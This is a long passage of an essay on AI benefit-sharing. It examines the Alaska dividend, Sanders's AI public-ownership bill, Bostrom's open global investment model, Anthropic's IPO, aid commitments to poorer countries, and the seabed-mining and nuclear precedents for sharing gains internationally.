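A state law set a formula for the dividend, and for three decades governors and legislators generally followed it. Then the oil price fell, and the state ran a budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, so each Alaskan received $1,022 instead of roughly twice as much. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula entitled residents to the full amount.

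The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). The constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made no exception for dividends. The formula therefore didn't entitle anyone to money. The legislature has to appropriate the dividend each year, and the governor may veto it. The court left in place the ban on spending the fund's principal.

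Since then the dividend has depended on politics as much as on the fund. Mike Dunleavy, who followed Walker as governor, had promised voters the full formula amount. Sanders's bill lists the recent payments as $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and consumer prices have more than tripled since.

The fund could pay a larger dividend. Five per cent of $91.2 billion is about $4.6 billion, or roughly $6,200 for each of Alaska's 740,000 people, so a $1,000 dividend takes about a sixth of that amount. Most of the fund's yearly payout goes to public services, which Alaskans also use.

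Sanders's bill has the same weakness. It only authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's value each year, so nobody would receive money until Congress passed a separate spending law. Sanders's office wrote that the act would "guarantee" that the gains improved everyone's lives, but no American could sue for an unpaid $1,000. The bill also allows spending on health care, education and housing as well as direct payments. If Congress divided the money as Alaska did in 2025, each person would get about $170 in cash and the rest would pay for services.

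The AI fund would be less secure than Alaska's in one respect, because legislators could abolish it or sell its shares by passing an ordinary law. Alaska's legislators can cut the dividend, but they need voters' approval to spend the principal. Still, cutting the dividend is politically risky because voters notice every autumn, and the payments have continued for more than forty years. Donors who abandon a philanthropic pledge face no comparable group of people who expect a cheque and can vote them out.

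### The government as owner and regulator

A government that owned shares in AI companies would gain when they prospered, but it would also decide how strictly to regulate them. Abdullahi (2026) raised this conflict in discussing Altman's offer in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. The amounts could be large. The government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel rose with the share price to as much as $61 billion before falling back to about $41 billion.

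Sanders's bill would give voters the same conflict of interest. Suppose regulators concluded that the most capable models were unsafe and delayed them for two years, and the value of AI companies fell by 10%. The fund would lose $700 billion, and each person's annual payment would fall by about $100. A politician who supported the delay would have to defend that cut to 340 million people. A payment meant to make up for the risks of AI would therefore give people a reason to accept more risk.

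Supporters can reply that the conflict already exists. The federal government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, much like owning about a fifth of every profitable company, and it still regulates banks and drug makers. Sanders also designed his fund to restrain the companies, telling reporters that he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no". A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards. Those representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for this. Half of the votes is enough to block anything that needs a majority.

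Of the 2026 proposals, the bill comes closest to meeting the condition of refusal. Altman's proposed 5% stake would give the government very little power to stop OpenAI, even if the shares carried votes. The bill would also apply to shares with special voting rights, because a company would have to issue new shares proportionally within each class. On its face, that includes the single share that gives Anthropic's founders their majority.

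But two of the bill's terms would limit the commission's power over an AGI race. The first is how its members are chosen. Sanders's office said the candidates would come from a list of bipartisan names, but under the bill, the Senate majority leader lists candidates for four seats, the Speaker of the House lists candidates for the other three, and the president chooses from those lists. The two leaders must consult members of the other party about only five of the seats. No more than four commissioners may belong to one party, but a party that held the presidency and both chambers could fill all seven seats with people it trusted.

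The second bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their conduct. This is sensible protection for customers, since someone who controlled half of every AI company could easily fix prices. But it would also make it hard for the commission to slow the whole industry. In the race model of Bova and colleagues, firms cut safety because they fear losing to each other, and a common owner could remove that fear by telling all of them to wait. Under the bill, the commission could tell one company to wait but might break the law if it told them all. Congress could fix this with an exception for safety decisions.

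### Gains that may not come, and investors who may not stay

A public fund also exposes its recipients to the stock market. Futurism objected that OpenAI's proposal ties people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts when the government could expand tested programmes such as unemployment insurance. OpenAI's design partly reduces this risk, because a fund that also owned other kinds of businesses would lose less if AI companies failed. Sanders's fund would hold only shares in AI companies and would base each year's payment on its average value over twelve months, so a crash would reduce payments within about a year.

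Sanders's office argued that if the companies lost value, they would bear the loss and not the government. The Treasury would indeed lose no money, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on $1,000 a year would be hurt. A better defence of Sanders's fund is that, like Anthropic's, it would have the most to pay out if AI replaced many workers, and fewer people would need the money if AI disappointed. It would pay nothing after a catastrophe, but people would have received some yearly payments beforehand.

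The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* criticizes Altman's offer more sharply, arguing that either the promises about AI are hype and 5% is worth little, or they are true and 5% does not nearly cover the damage. Some arithmetic supports the second claim. Replacing the wages of a tenth of American workers would take $960 billion a year. A fund that held 5% of every AI company and paid out 5% of its value each year could cover that only if those companies were worth $384 trillion, more than three times gross world product. With Sanders's 50% stake, they would need to be worth about $38 trillion, which is high but not absurd if AI transforms the economy.

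Taking half, however, could scare off the investors the companies depend on. A one-time surprise tax does not affect later decisions, because nobody can change what they have already invested. But Sanders's tax also has a continuing part, which would require a taxed company to give the fund one free share for every share it issued to investors or staff.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after the first tax, with the fund owning half and private investors the other half. It sells $100 billion of new shares to pay for data centres, which raises its value to $1.1 trillion. The fund still owns half, worth $550 billion, and the new investors hold their $100 billion. The earlier private owners are left with $450 billion, down from $500 billion. Selling shares would cost them fifty cents for every dollar raised, so the company would try to borrow instead, or grow more slowly. A start-up would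 also lose half its shares when its AI sales passed $200 million.

Opponents would probably also argue in court that the tax takes private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. Sanders wrote it as an excise, a kind of tax that Congress has wide power to levy, but nobody knows how judges would treat an excise that takes half of a company.

Sanders answers the charge of seizure by saying that the companies took something first. According to the bill's findings, AI is a public resource whose value comes from books, code, songs and conversations that companies used without permission or payment. This argument concerns what the companies owe for their materials, not for the danger they create, so it would apply equally to a perfectly safe AI. Most Americans would also benefit from the exchange, since the richest tenth own 93% of all shares, according to Gardels, and would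 bear most of the cost. Sanders regards slower investment as part of the purpose, and his office wrote that people must be able to slow AI down. Those who bear the risk and own no shares may well agree with him, unless the careful companies are the ones that slow down.

### The 96% outside the United States

All these plans pay Americans, who are about 4% of the people exposed to the danger. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's paper deals mostly with the United States, although it adds that the solutions "must ultimately be global". Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI's wealth must benefit humanity because AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", but his bill would pay only people in the United States. A Nigerian novelist or a Polish programmer whose work trained the same models would get nothing. If the fund shared its $350 billion among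 everyone alive, each person would receive about $44 a year, which would increase the income of the woman who lives on $800 a year by 5.5%.

The bill would even reduce what the rest of the world can hope for. Issuing as many new shares as OpenAI already has would cut a 26% stake, like the one the OpenAI Foundation received in 2025, to 13%. The 5% of Anthropic intended for its public benefit fund would fall to 2.5%, and the founders' pledged shares would lose half their value. These pledges are weak, but their terms don't limit them to one country.

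Other governments could copy the American plans. Fortune (2026) reported that Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia had begun planning AI-focused sovereign wealth funds. But few of them have leading AI developers to tax, and a government without one can only buy shares at the market price. Sixty-seven countries have sovereign wealth funds, according to Sanders's bill. MGX, a state-backed firm from Abu Dhabi, took part in OpenAI's November round, so Abu Dhabi already owns part of the company while the American public does not. Azerbaijan's state oil fund could spend $1.25 billion to buy $125 of OpenAI shares for each of the country's ten million people.

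### Shares that anyone may buy

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under a government's rules, and that people, funds and governments worldwide should be free to buy their shares. Bostrom considers today's arrangements a rough approximation of this and mainly wants to resist changes, such as nationalisation, that would lead away from it.

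In his example, a single company in the United States sells shares to the public. It might have several classes of share, carrying one, ten or a thousand votes per share. Everyone could buy the first class, while only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Rival powers such as China would be welcome to invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government could still forbid dangerous products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or make foreigners sell their shares. Some of the company's data centres would be in other countries, which could seize them if the US government broke these promises.

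Bostrom expects wide ownership to protect the arrangement. People who own shares have a reason to defend property rights, and a foreign government that owns part of the leading company has less reason to race against it. These incentives are plausible, but he admits that AGI would put any such structure under great strain. His plan would rule out Sanders's bill, since taking half of a company's shares is close to what he wants governments to renounce. It would allow ordinary taxes, which he counts as another way to spread the gains.

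He also argues that his model is fairer than an American government project, using the Gini coefficient. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans owned equal parts of a national AGI project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. Shares in existing companies are less unequal, at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, because many people outside America own some. Sanders's bill, which would leave half of the shares with investors, would score at most 0.94 by the same method. These differences are small. An equal share for each person alive would score 0, but Bostrom doesn't propose something like it because he thinks governments and investors with power today would never accept it. He concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence under his model, and asks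 what realistic alternative would give them more.

Even so, being able to buy shares does not compensate anyone for a risk. Someone who spends $83 on a share worth $83 has swapped one asset for another. She will do well if the company succeeds, and the share may insure her against losing her job to AI, but the seller has given her nothing for the danger she already faced. The people who most need such insurance have the least money to buy it. If a fund or charity bought shares for them, as Bostrom suggests, they would receive a payment, but it would come from the fund or charity and not from the company that creates the risk.

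### Who could subscribe to Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is a fair test of how open global investment is in practice, since a leading AI developer was selling shares to the public. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, roughly 7% of those outstanding. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that up to 20% of the offering was for individual investors. That is at most 196 million shares, or about $16 billion.

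Britain is the only country outside the United States where small investors are known to have had their own offer. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reported that they could apply through RetailBook, a British platform, until 18 November at £63 a share. The two countries together have about 5% of the world's population. Small investors elsewhere had to wait for trading to begin and needed a broker with access to American shares.

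The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. Investors who had bought at the $83 offering price were up 17% at the close, while those who bought at the opening price were down 13%. If small investors received their full 20%, they gained about $2.8 billion on the first day. Access to the offering price was therefore valuable, and a company that wanted to benefit the world could reserve discounted shares for people in countries that listings usually leave out. But one share at the offering price would cost the woman who lives on $800 a year more than five weeks' income.

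The large buyers were also mostly American. Six companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, and only one of them, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, is not American. The other five are AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. No ordinary shareholder, in any country, can outvote the founders. Bostrom's ideal version would spread both profits and votes widely, but Anthropic offered the public mainly the profits.

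A foreign government that bought about 24,000 Anthropic shares could sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, a right its citizens do not get by being exposed to the danger. Bostrom counts such suits among the powers that other governments would have. Azerbaijan's oil fund could buy that many shares in a morning. It would probably lose the case, but the country's villagers would for the first time have somebody with the right to bring it.

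## Access commitments to poorer countries

Azerbaijan has oil money to spend on shares in AI companies, but most poor countries have nothing similar. Governments and AI companies have mainly offered these countries access to computing power and AI models, training for engineers, and some funding to pay for these.

### What can be shared, and why

In their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, Dennis and colleagues separated what a company or state can share from its reasons for sharing. They divided what can be shared into three groups, following the order in which companies build AI, sell it and profit from it.

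| What is shared | Forms it can take | Who gains first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, cloud computing, data, training methods, education for engineers | Local AI developers | Each resource is of little use without the others |
| Access to finished models | Free or cheap use over the internet, or models that anyone can download | People with devices, connections and skills | Many people have none of these |
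| Money | Cash, company shares, a global fund | Whomever the payer chooses | Shareholders or voters must agree to give it away |

The reason for sharing often determines what gets shared. A donor who wants to reduce poverty might send cash, which a family can spend on medicine as well as on AI. A donor who wants other countries to have technological self-determination, meaning the ability to build, adopt and regulate technology on their own terms, would send chips and train engineers. A state pursuing foreign policy goals has more reason to offer finished products, which win customers and allies without creating competitors.

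These reasons can conflict. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, advised the US government to support access to AI applications abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning other countries' own computing power for the most advanced AI. A Kenyan farmer might benefit from such an application just as much as if it were offered as charity, but Kenya would become more dependent on American suppliers.

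Dennis and colleagues do not include compensation among the three motives for sharing AI's benefits. They discuss risk mostly under foreign policy, because a state might share the benefits to persuade others to accept safety rules. Sharing for that reason would reward a country for its cooperation, so a country whose cooperation nobody needed would get nothing, however much danger it faced.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, come closer to treating a share of the gains as something people are owed. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI, for five reasons: some human rights cannot be met without technology, inventors can often do great good with little sacrifice, it is unfair that birthplace decides so much of people's lives, inventions draw on knowledge that people everywhere built up,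 and the rules of the world economy are unjust. They mention the technology's danger only in a closing list of undeveloped arguments, noting that people exposed to widely dispersed risk may be owed payment.

Like Sanders's argument about books and code, all five reasons would hold even if AI were perfectly safe, so a company that honoured them would not yet have compensated anyone for the risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that a claim based on human rights ends once a person's basic needs are met. By contrast, a claim based on risk would also belong to a well-off person in Norway, and it would grow with the danger. They also distinguish the claim to benefit from any right to decide how the technology is governed, so the claim gives nobody the power to refuse.

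### What governments and companies have promised

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, part of a series of international meetings that began in 2023. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund to help developing countries use AI (UN News, 2026). He said the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. That comparison is true only of the very largest companies. For Anthropic, $3 billion would be more than 4% of annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

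The fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, according to the speech text published by the UN. Its $3 billion target comes to 44 cents for each of the roughly 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. That is less than a twentieth of what the shares intended for Anthropic's public benefit fund were worth at the offering price. The target does not oblige any government or company to contribute.

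Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, and that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN network to help countries develop and share expertise in AI, according to *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, a report by the Kenyan news outlet Eastleigh Voice. The summit's discussions were meant to lead up to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum planned for Geneva in July. Dennis and colleagues had suggested the Dialogue as a place to work out benefit-sharing, but warned that UN processes often move too slowly for AI. Such a forum can build support for a fund but cannot require anyone to contribute.

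The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, to train people and widen access in developing countries. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI projects in Africa, which is about $100 million, or seven cents for each African. America's export bank also helps poorer countries buy American AI, and authorised nearly $8 million of financing for this between January 2020 and September 2023. The buyer normally has to repay this financing, and the money goes to an American supplier.

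In 2023, China named "shared benefits" as one of three fundamental principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. It promised to support AI infrastructure in poorer countries and give them access to AI products, but the initiative is a statement of principles without a budget.

In 2024, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, the largest sum promised to a single poor country. The programme includes an innovation lab in Nairobi for local entrepreneurs. OpenAI's work with the Gates Foundation in Rwandan clinics is smaller but closer to a gift.

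| Commitment | Sum | Gift or sale | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN global fund, proposed 2026 | $3 billion target | Gift | Nobody |
| US partnership, 2024 | $100 million | Gift | The administration that pledged it, politically |
| AI programme for Africa, 2023 | About $100 million | Gift | The donors, politically |
| US export bank, 2020–2023 | Nearly $8 million | Sale on credit | The buyer, who must repay |
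| China's initiative, 2023 | No budget | Aid and sales | Nobody |
| Microsoft and G42 in Kenya, 2024 | $1 billion | Investment, presumably for profit | The companies, as far as they have signed contracts |
| OpenAI and the Gates Foundation in Rwanda | $50 million | Gift | The donors, under whatever they have agreed with each other |

The export bank's figure is the smallest, but officials had approved it for specific purchases, while most of the other figures are targets or pledges. The sales are the most likely of the commitments in the table to be enforceable in court. An export loan mainly binds the poorer country.

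### Who could use the access

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that a benefit should count only if a person can actually enjoy it. By that test, free access to an AI model gives nothing to someone who cannot get online and has nobody to use it for her. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection. Dennis and colleagues report that 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. A study they cite found that 47% of the region's city residents had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents. If a company gave its best model to everyone in the region, about seven out of eight rural people could not get online to use it. Some would still benefit indirectly, for example through a nurse who used the model at a clinic.

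Other people cannot afford access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, or 30% of the income of the woman who lives on $800. Companies that pay for a model by the amount of text it processes could spend about $18 a month on moderate use of Anthropic's Claude, which was 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. These prices have been falling quickly, and there are free versions with limits on use. AI companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. However, customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price, and Dennis and colleagues doubted that companies reported to be losing money would cut prices much further.

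Some people cannot get access at any price. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea or Syria, which together have about a fifth of the world's population. Some of these governments block access themselves, and there are security reasons for some of the other restrictions, but people in these countries bear the same risk from AGI as people who can use ChatGPT.

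### Sharing as part of a bargain

None of these commitments depends on what the poorer country does about AI safety. Three proposals would make sharing part of an international agreement in which every country also accepts limits on dangerous AI.

The strictest proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and order cloud companies to stop such training. The consortium would begin with narrow systems for problems such as curing cancer and share the results with all members. Sharing them would cost little because the discoveries are information. If the consortium later built general-purpose systems that it judged safe, members would divide the economic gains too.

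Miotti, one of the three, then drafted a treaty with a similar limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require states to prohibit models above the limit. Article VII commits them only to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, and sets no amount, deadline or recipient. The limit is a tenth of the size at which Sanders's bill would count a model as large, so the treaty would ban some AI products that people already use. A poor country that joined today would lose those products at once in return for a promise to collaborate on sharing future ones.

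The third proposal is *Chips for Peace* (2024) by O'Keefe, lead author of the Windfall Clause, who modelled it loosely on the nuclear bargains of the 1950s and 1960s. Member countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. Rich members would contribute most, and recipients would help decide what they received. They might choose cheap access to models, computing power to run them, help adapting them to local needs, training or cash. O'Keefe uses the word "compensates", but he means compensation for the costs of regulation and non-proliferation.

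| Proposal | What poorer members give | What they get | Who enforces the sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A ban on advanced AI development at home | Discoveries, a share of later gains and some influence | Not specified |
| Draft treaty | The same ban, and reports on large stocks of chips | Cooperation on sharing measures | Nobody yet; members would negotiate an agency |
| Chips for Peace | Safety rules and export controls | A package that they help to design | Inspectors, peer review and pressure from powerful members, with expulsion as the last step |

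In each case, poorer countries would receive a share in return for not adding to the danger. The MAGIC proposal cites a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model. A poor country's promise not to train one is therefore worth little to the others. A country with spare electricity and weak laws has more to bargain with, because a company trying to escape the ban might build a data centre there, but it faces the same risk as a country that could never attract one. A country that did not join would face MAGIC's export controls and have no right to its discoveries, but an accident at MAGIC could still kill its people.

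Membership could still be valuable because these agreements, if they worked, would lower the risk itself. MAGIC would also stop building if it could not show that its systems were safe, and poorer countries' governments would belong to the body making that decision. This comes closer than a gift does to meeting the condition of refusal. At present these governments have little say. A UN study cited by Dennis and colleagues found that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN.

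The penalties would work much better against poor members than against rich ones. Under Chips for Peace, a country that broke the safety rules could lose access to advanced chips and models. If the United States regulated AI properly but stopped sharing its benefits, the others could hardly punish it by cutting it off from chips that American companies design. O'Keefe also warns that arms control agreements have persistently lacked money.

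Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. The recipient might end up no better off than it would have been without the restriction.

Export rules can change quickly enough to make this a practical concern. Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted every country into three groups for access to advanced chips. Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, while most countries, including Kenya, were in a middle group with limits. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, a week before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration intended to repeal it and replace it with a simpler one. Countries in the middle group had no vote on either decision.

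### When sharing adds to the danger

In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let every rival use the design for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use it as an example of how much good sharing can do. They contrast it with the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented life-saving forceps for difficult births in the early 1600s and kept them secret for generations. Wider use of a powerful AI model could endanger strangers in a way that wider use of seat belts or forceps would not, because the abilities that help a laboratory design a vaccine might also help someone make a biological weapon.

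A year of free access to a $20-a-month model is worth less than $240 to a person who wouldn't have bought it at that price. At the equal rate of $17,000 for a 1% risk of death, $240 compensates for a risk of about one in 7,000. If opening the model to everyone raised each person's risk by more than that, that person would be worse off. People without internet access would bear the extra risk and receive nothing.

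Sharing could also speed up the race to build AGI. In the earlier example from the race model, a narrow lead left a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader shares its technology and its lead halves, that chance rises to 80%. If the leader and its rival instead each offer to share enough money that losing matters half as much to the other, the chance falls to 20%. The concern about speeding up the race applies to countries that already have plenty of chips and engineers, not to countries like Rwanda, which would not become a competitor if given a model.

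The model supports a common proposal to share money or finished services and keep the most dangerous technology closed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest sharing tools or services when publishing the knowledge behind them would be unsafe. Dennis and colleagues favour providing narrow applications for health, farming and public services, along with internet cables and phone masts, which poorer countries need anyway. Some sharing would even reduce the danger, since AI that detects new diseases or defends computers against attack protects both the country that gives it and the one that receives it. The United States already shares satellite positions with other governments, including China, because a collision in orbit would harm everyone.

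Another answer is staged access, in which a developer keeps a model on its own computers and lets people use it over the internet, limiting what they can change and recording how they use it. The developer can widen access as it learns more about the risks. Donors can similarly lend cloud computing instead of shipping chips, check that nobody is using it to train a dangerous model, and withdraw it if somebody is. Chips with built-in controls might one day let donors do the same with hardware abroad, but engineers do not yet know how well these controls would work.

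These safeguards make the promise easier to break. A company that can cut off a terrorist's access to a model can also cut off a hospital's, and the hospital has no way to stop it. A hospital could keep using a model it had downloaded, but so could a terrorist. O'Keefe asks for benefits that empower the recipients but are of no use to a country that takes them and then leaves the agreement. He regards designing such benefits as an unsolved problem.

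Cash avoids much of the difficulty, because a donor cannot switch it off from abroad once it is paid, and an extra $100 for a poor family does not help anyone build a weapon. A phone mast has similar advantages. But donors are reluctant to give cash. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 did. Giving access to a model costs its owner much less and may create a customer.

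### If the promise to Kenya were broken

Kenya is poor, although its average income is somewhat above the World Bank's limit for a low-income country. The $1 billion from Microsoft and G42 comes to about $18 for each of its roughly 55 million people, but it is an investment that the companies presumably expect to earn back. If the UN's fund reached its target and divided the money by population, Kenya would get about $24 million, or 44 cents a person. Its share of the £80 million for Africa would be under $4 million. Together, the two gifts would come to about 50 cents a person.

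Suppose Microsoft and G42 built only half of what they announced. If Kenya's government had signed a contract with dates and penalties, it could sue or go to arbitration, and it might win money for its losses. If the companies had only announced a plan, it would probably have no claim. It could look for another supplier, perhaps a Chinese one, and rivalry between the United States and China probably protects Kenya better at present than any legal right does. If the UN fund never raised the money it sought, Kenya would have no one to sue, because nobody had promised to contribute.

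Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that comes to rely on foreign AI could be more vulnerable than if it had never received access, because it might have stopped training people to do the work. Suppose Kenyan clinics came to rely on an American model for diagnosis, and the US government then threatened to cut off access unless Kenya supported it in an unrelated trade dispute. Kenya could prepare by keeping a downloaded model as a backup, storing its patients' data at home, and insisting on a long notice period in the contract. The clinics could then stay open, though the backup would probably be less capable.

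Joining one of the proposed agreements would give Kenya a way to raise complaints. Under Miotti's draft, countries in a dispute would have to consult each other and settle it by negotiation or another peaceful method they agreed on, so any of them could avoid going before a judge. Kenya could also withdraw with six months' notice if it declared that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would then regain the right to train very large AI models, though it probably could not afford to. Kenya could also leave Chips for Peace, but it would lose its access to advanced chips.

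Only Kenya's government can use these remedies. It might accept a data centre near Nairobi in exchange for its support on export controls and consider that a good bargain, but a farmer in the countryside, who probably has no internet connection, would still have received nothing for bearing the risk.

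## Earlier international promises to share benefits

Governments have promised poorer countries a share of the gains from nuclear energy, seabed minerals, influenza vaccines and genetic data. O'Keefe modelled Chips for Peace on one of these agreements. The oldest has run for more than fifty years, so it is possible to check what the recipients got and what happened when a powerful country or industry didn't want to contribute.

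### Seabed minerals

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction should belong to humanity as a whole. Scattered over parts of it are polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Only a few rich countries had any prospect of collecting them. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took up Pardo's idea, declaring this part of the seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind" and barring states and companies from claiming them.

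A new International Seabed Authority would license all mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. An applicant would have to offer an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise could not buy the technology it needed on the open market, the miner would have to supply it on fair commercial terms. Miners would also pay the Authority, which would share the money among countries, with particular regard for the poorest. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, a miner would owe 5% of the value of its metal for the first ten years and 12% after that.

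These payments would have been small if spread across the world. A mine that sold $2 billion of metal a year would at first have owed $100 million a year, just over a cent for each person now alive. Promoters of seabed mining often cite a 2019 estimate that the nodules between Hawaii and Mexico contain $16 trillion of metal. If miners sold all of it, 5% of the proceeds would come to $100 per person in total. The technology and the reserved sites were probably worth more to poorer countries than the cash.

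President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, objecting to the compulsory technology transfer among other terms, and Britain and West Germany stayed out too. The Authority needed these countries because they had the mining companies and much of the money, so in 1994 governments agreed to rewrite the mining rules. The new agreement cancelled the compulsory transfer and left developing countries to get technology on the market or through joint ventures. It also ended members' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and replaced the fixed rates with rates to be negotiated later, in line with those for mining on land. Most industrial countries then joined. Poorer countries had given up their best terms to bring in the United States, which signed the 1994 agreement but has never joined the convention because its Senate has not approved it.

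The regime has shared no mining revenue so far because there has been no commercial mining. The Authority has issued exploration licences for 25 years without receiving an application for commercial mining, according to Alberts and Alegría in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Its contractors do train some scientists from developing countries, and a few small states have found partners for the reserved areas. In 2011, a company now owned by the Canadian firm The Metals Company obtained a contract to explore one of these areas with sponsorship from Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people.

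The Metals Company has since turned to the United States. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) reported that in January 2026 NOAA began accepting a single application for both exploration and commercial mining. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reported that NOAA had certified an exploration application from the company, and that two conservation groups had sued because the agency kept the supporting documents from the public. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expects a decision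 on its combined application by mid-December 2026. A favourable decision would only start the environmental review, so the company could not begin mining immediately.

Companies have requested or obtained rights from the United States to an area about half the size of the one the Authority has designated in the same part of the Pacific. Alberts and Alegría found that some of these claims overlap with areas reserved for developing countries. NOAA holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. Congress meant its 1980 law to fill the gap until a treaty was ready, and included a small tax to pay for America's part in any international sharing of the proceeds. The tax expired ten years later, so a company that mined under an American permit today would owe other countries nothing under that law.

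Other governments still have one way to resist. The convention forbids its members to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules. The Metals Company is looking for processing plants overseas as well as in the United States, and a member state that allowed the metal into its smelters would arguably be breaking the convention. Forty-six countries have called for a halt to deep-sea mining, but mostly because it could damage the ocean. It's unclear how many would turn away a cargo to defend a share of revenue worth a few cents a person.

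### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is a clearer exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. In return, Article IV confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed the parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge, taking into account the needs of developing regions. In Article VI, all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, promised to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

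Much of the practical help comes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which supports about 150 countries. It supplies radiotherapy machines and trains staff to run them, helps breeders develop hardier crops by irradiating seeds, and releases sterilised insects to shrink populations of pests such as the tsetse fly. Members set a yearly target for the programme's main fund, which has recently been a little over €90 million. Each country has a suggested share, and although payment is voluntary, most of the money usually arrives. The target comes to about one and a half cents a year for each of the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries.

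Inspections, by contrast, are funded mainly from the agency's regular budget, which members must pay into. Developing countries have complained about this difference for decades, and ask for technical cooperation money that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". Donors reply that they often give more than the target. In 2010, for example, the United States pledged $50 million to a separate fund for peaceful uses. But donors can stop their voluntary contributions at any time, while recipients must still accept inspections.

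Export controls are another grievance. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of sensitive technology. Many non-nuclear states argue that this took back part of what Article IV had promised them. The exporters answer that a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and that Article IV protects only activities that respect the ban on weapons. This is a reasonable reading of the treaty, but the group weakened its case in 2008, when it exempted India at the urging of the United States. India, which had never joined the treaty and had built nuclear weapons, gained access to civilian nuclear trade without renouncing those weapons, as the treaty's non-nuclear members had done.

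Non-nuclear states also say that the nuclear powers haven't kept their promise to disarm. The United States and Russia together still have more than 10,000 warheads, counting retired ones, although this is far fewer than at the height of the Cold War. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no country that has them has joined it.

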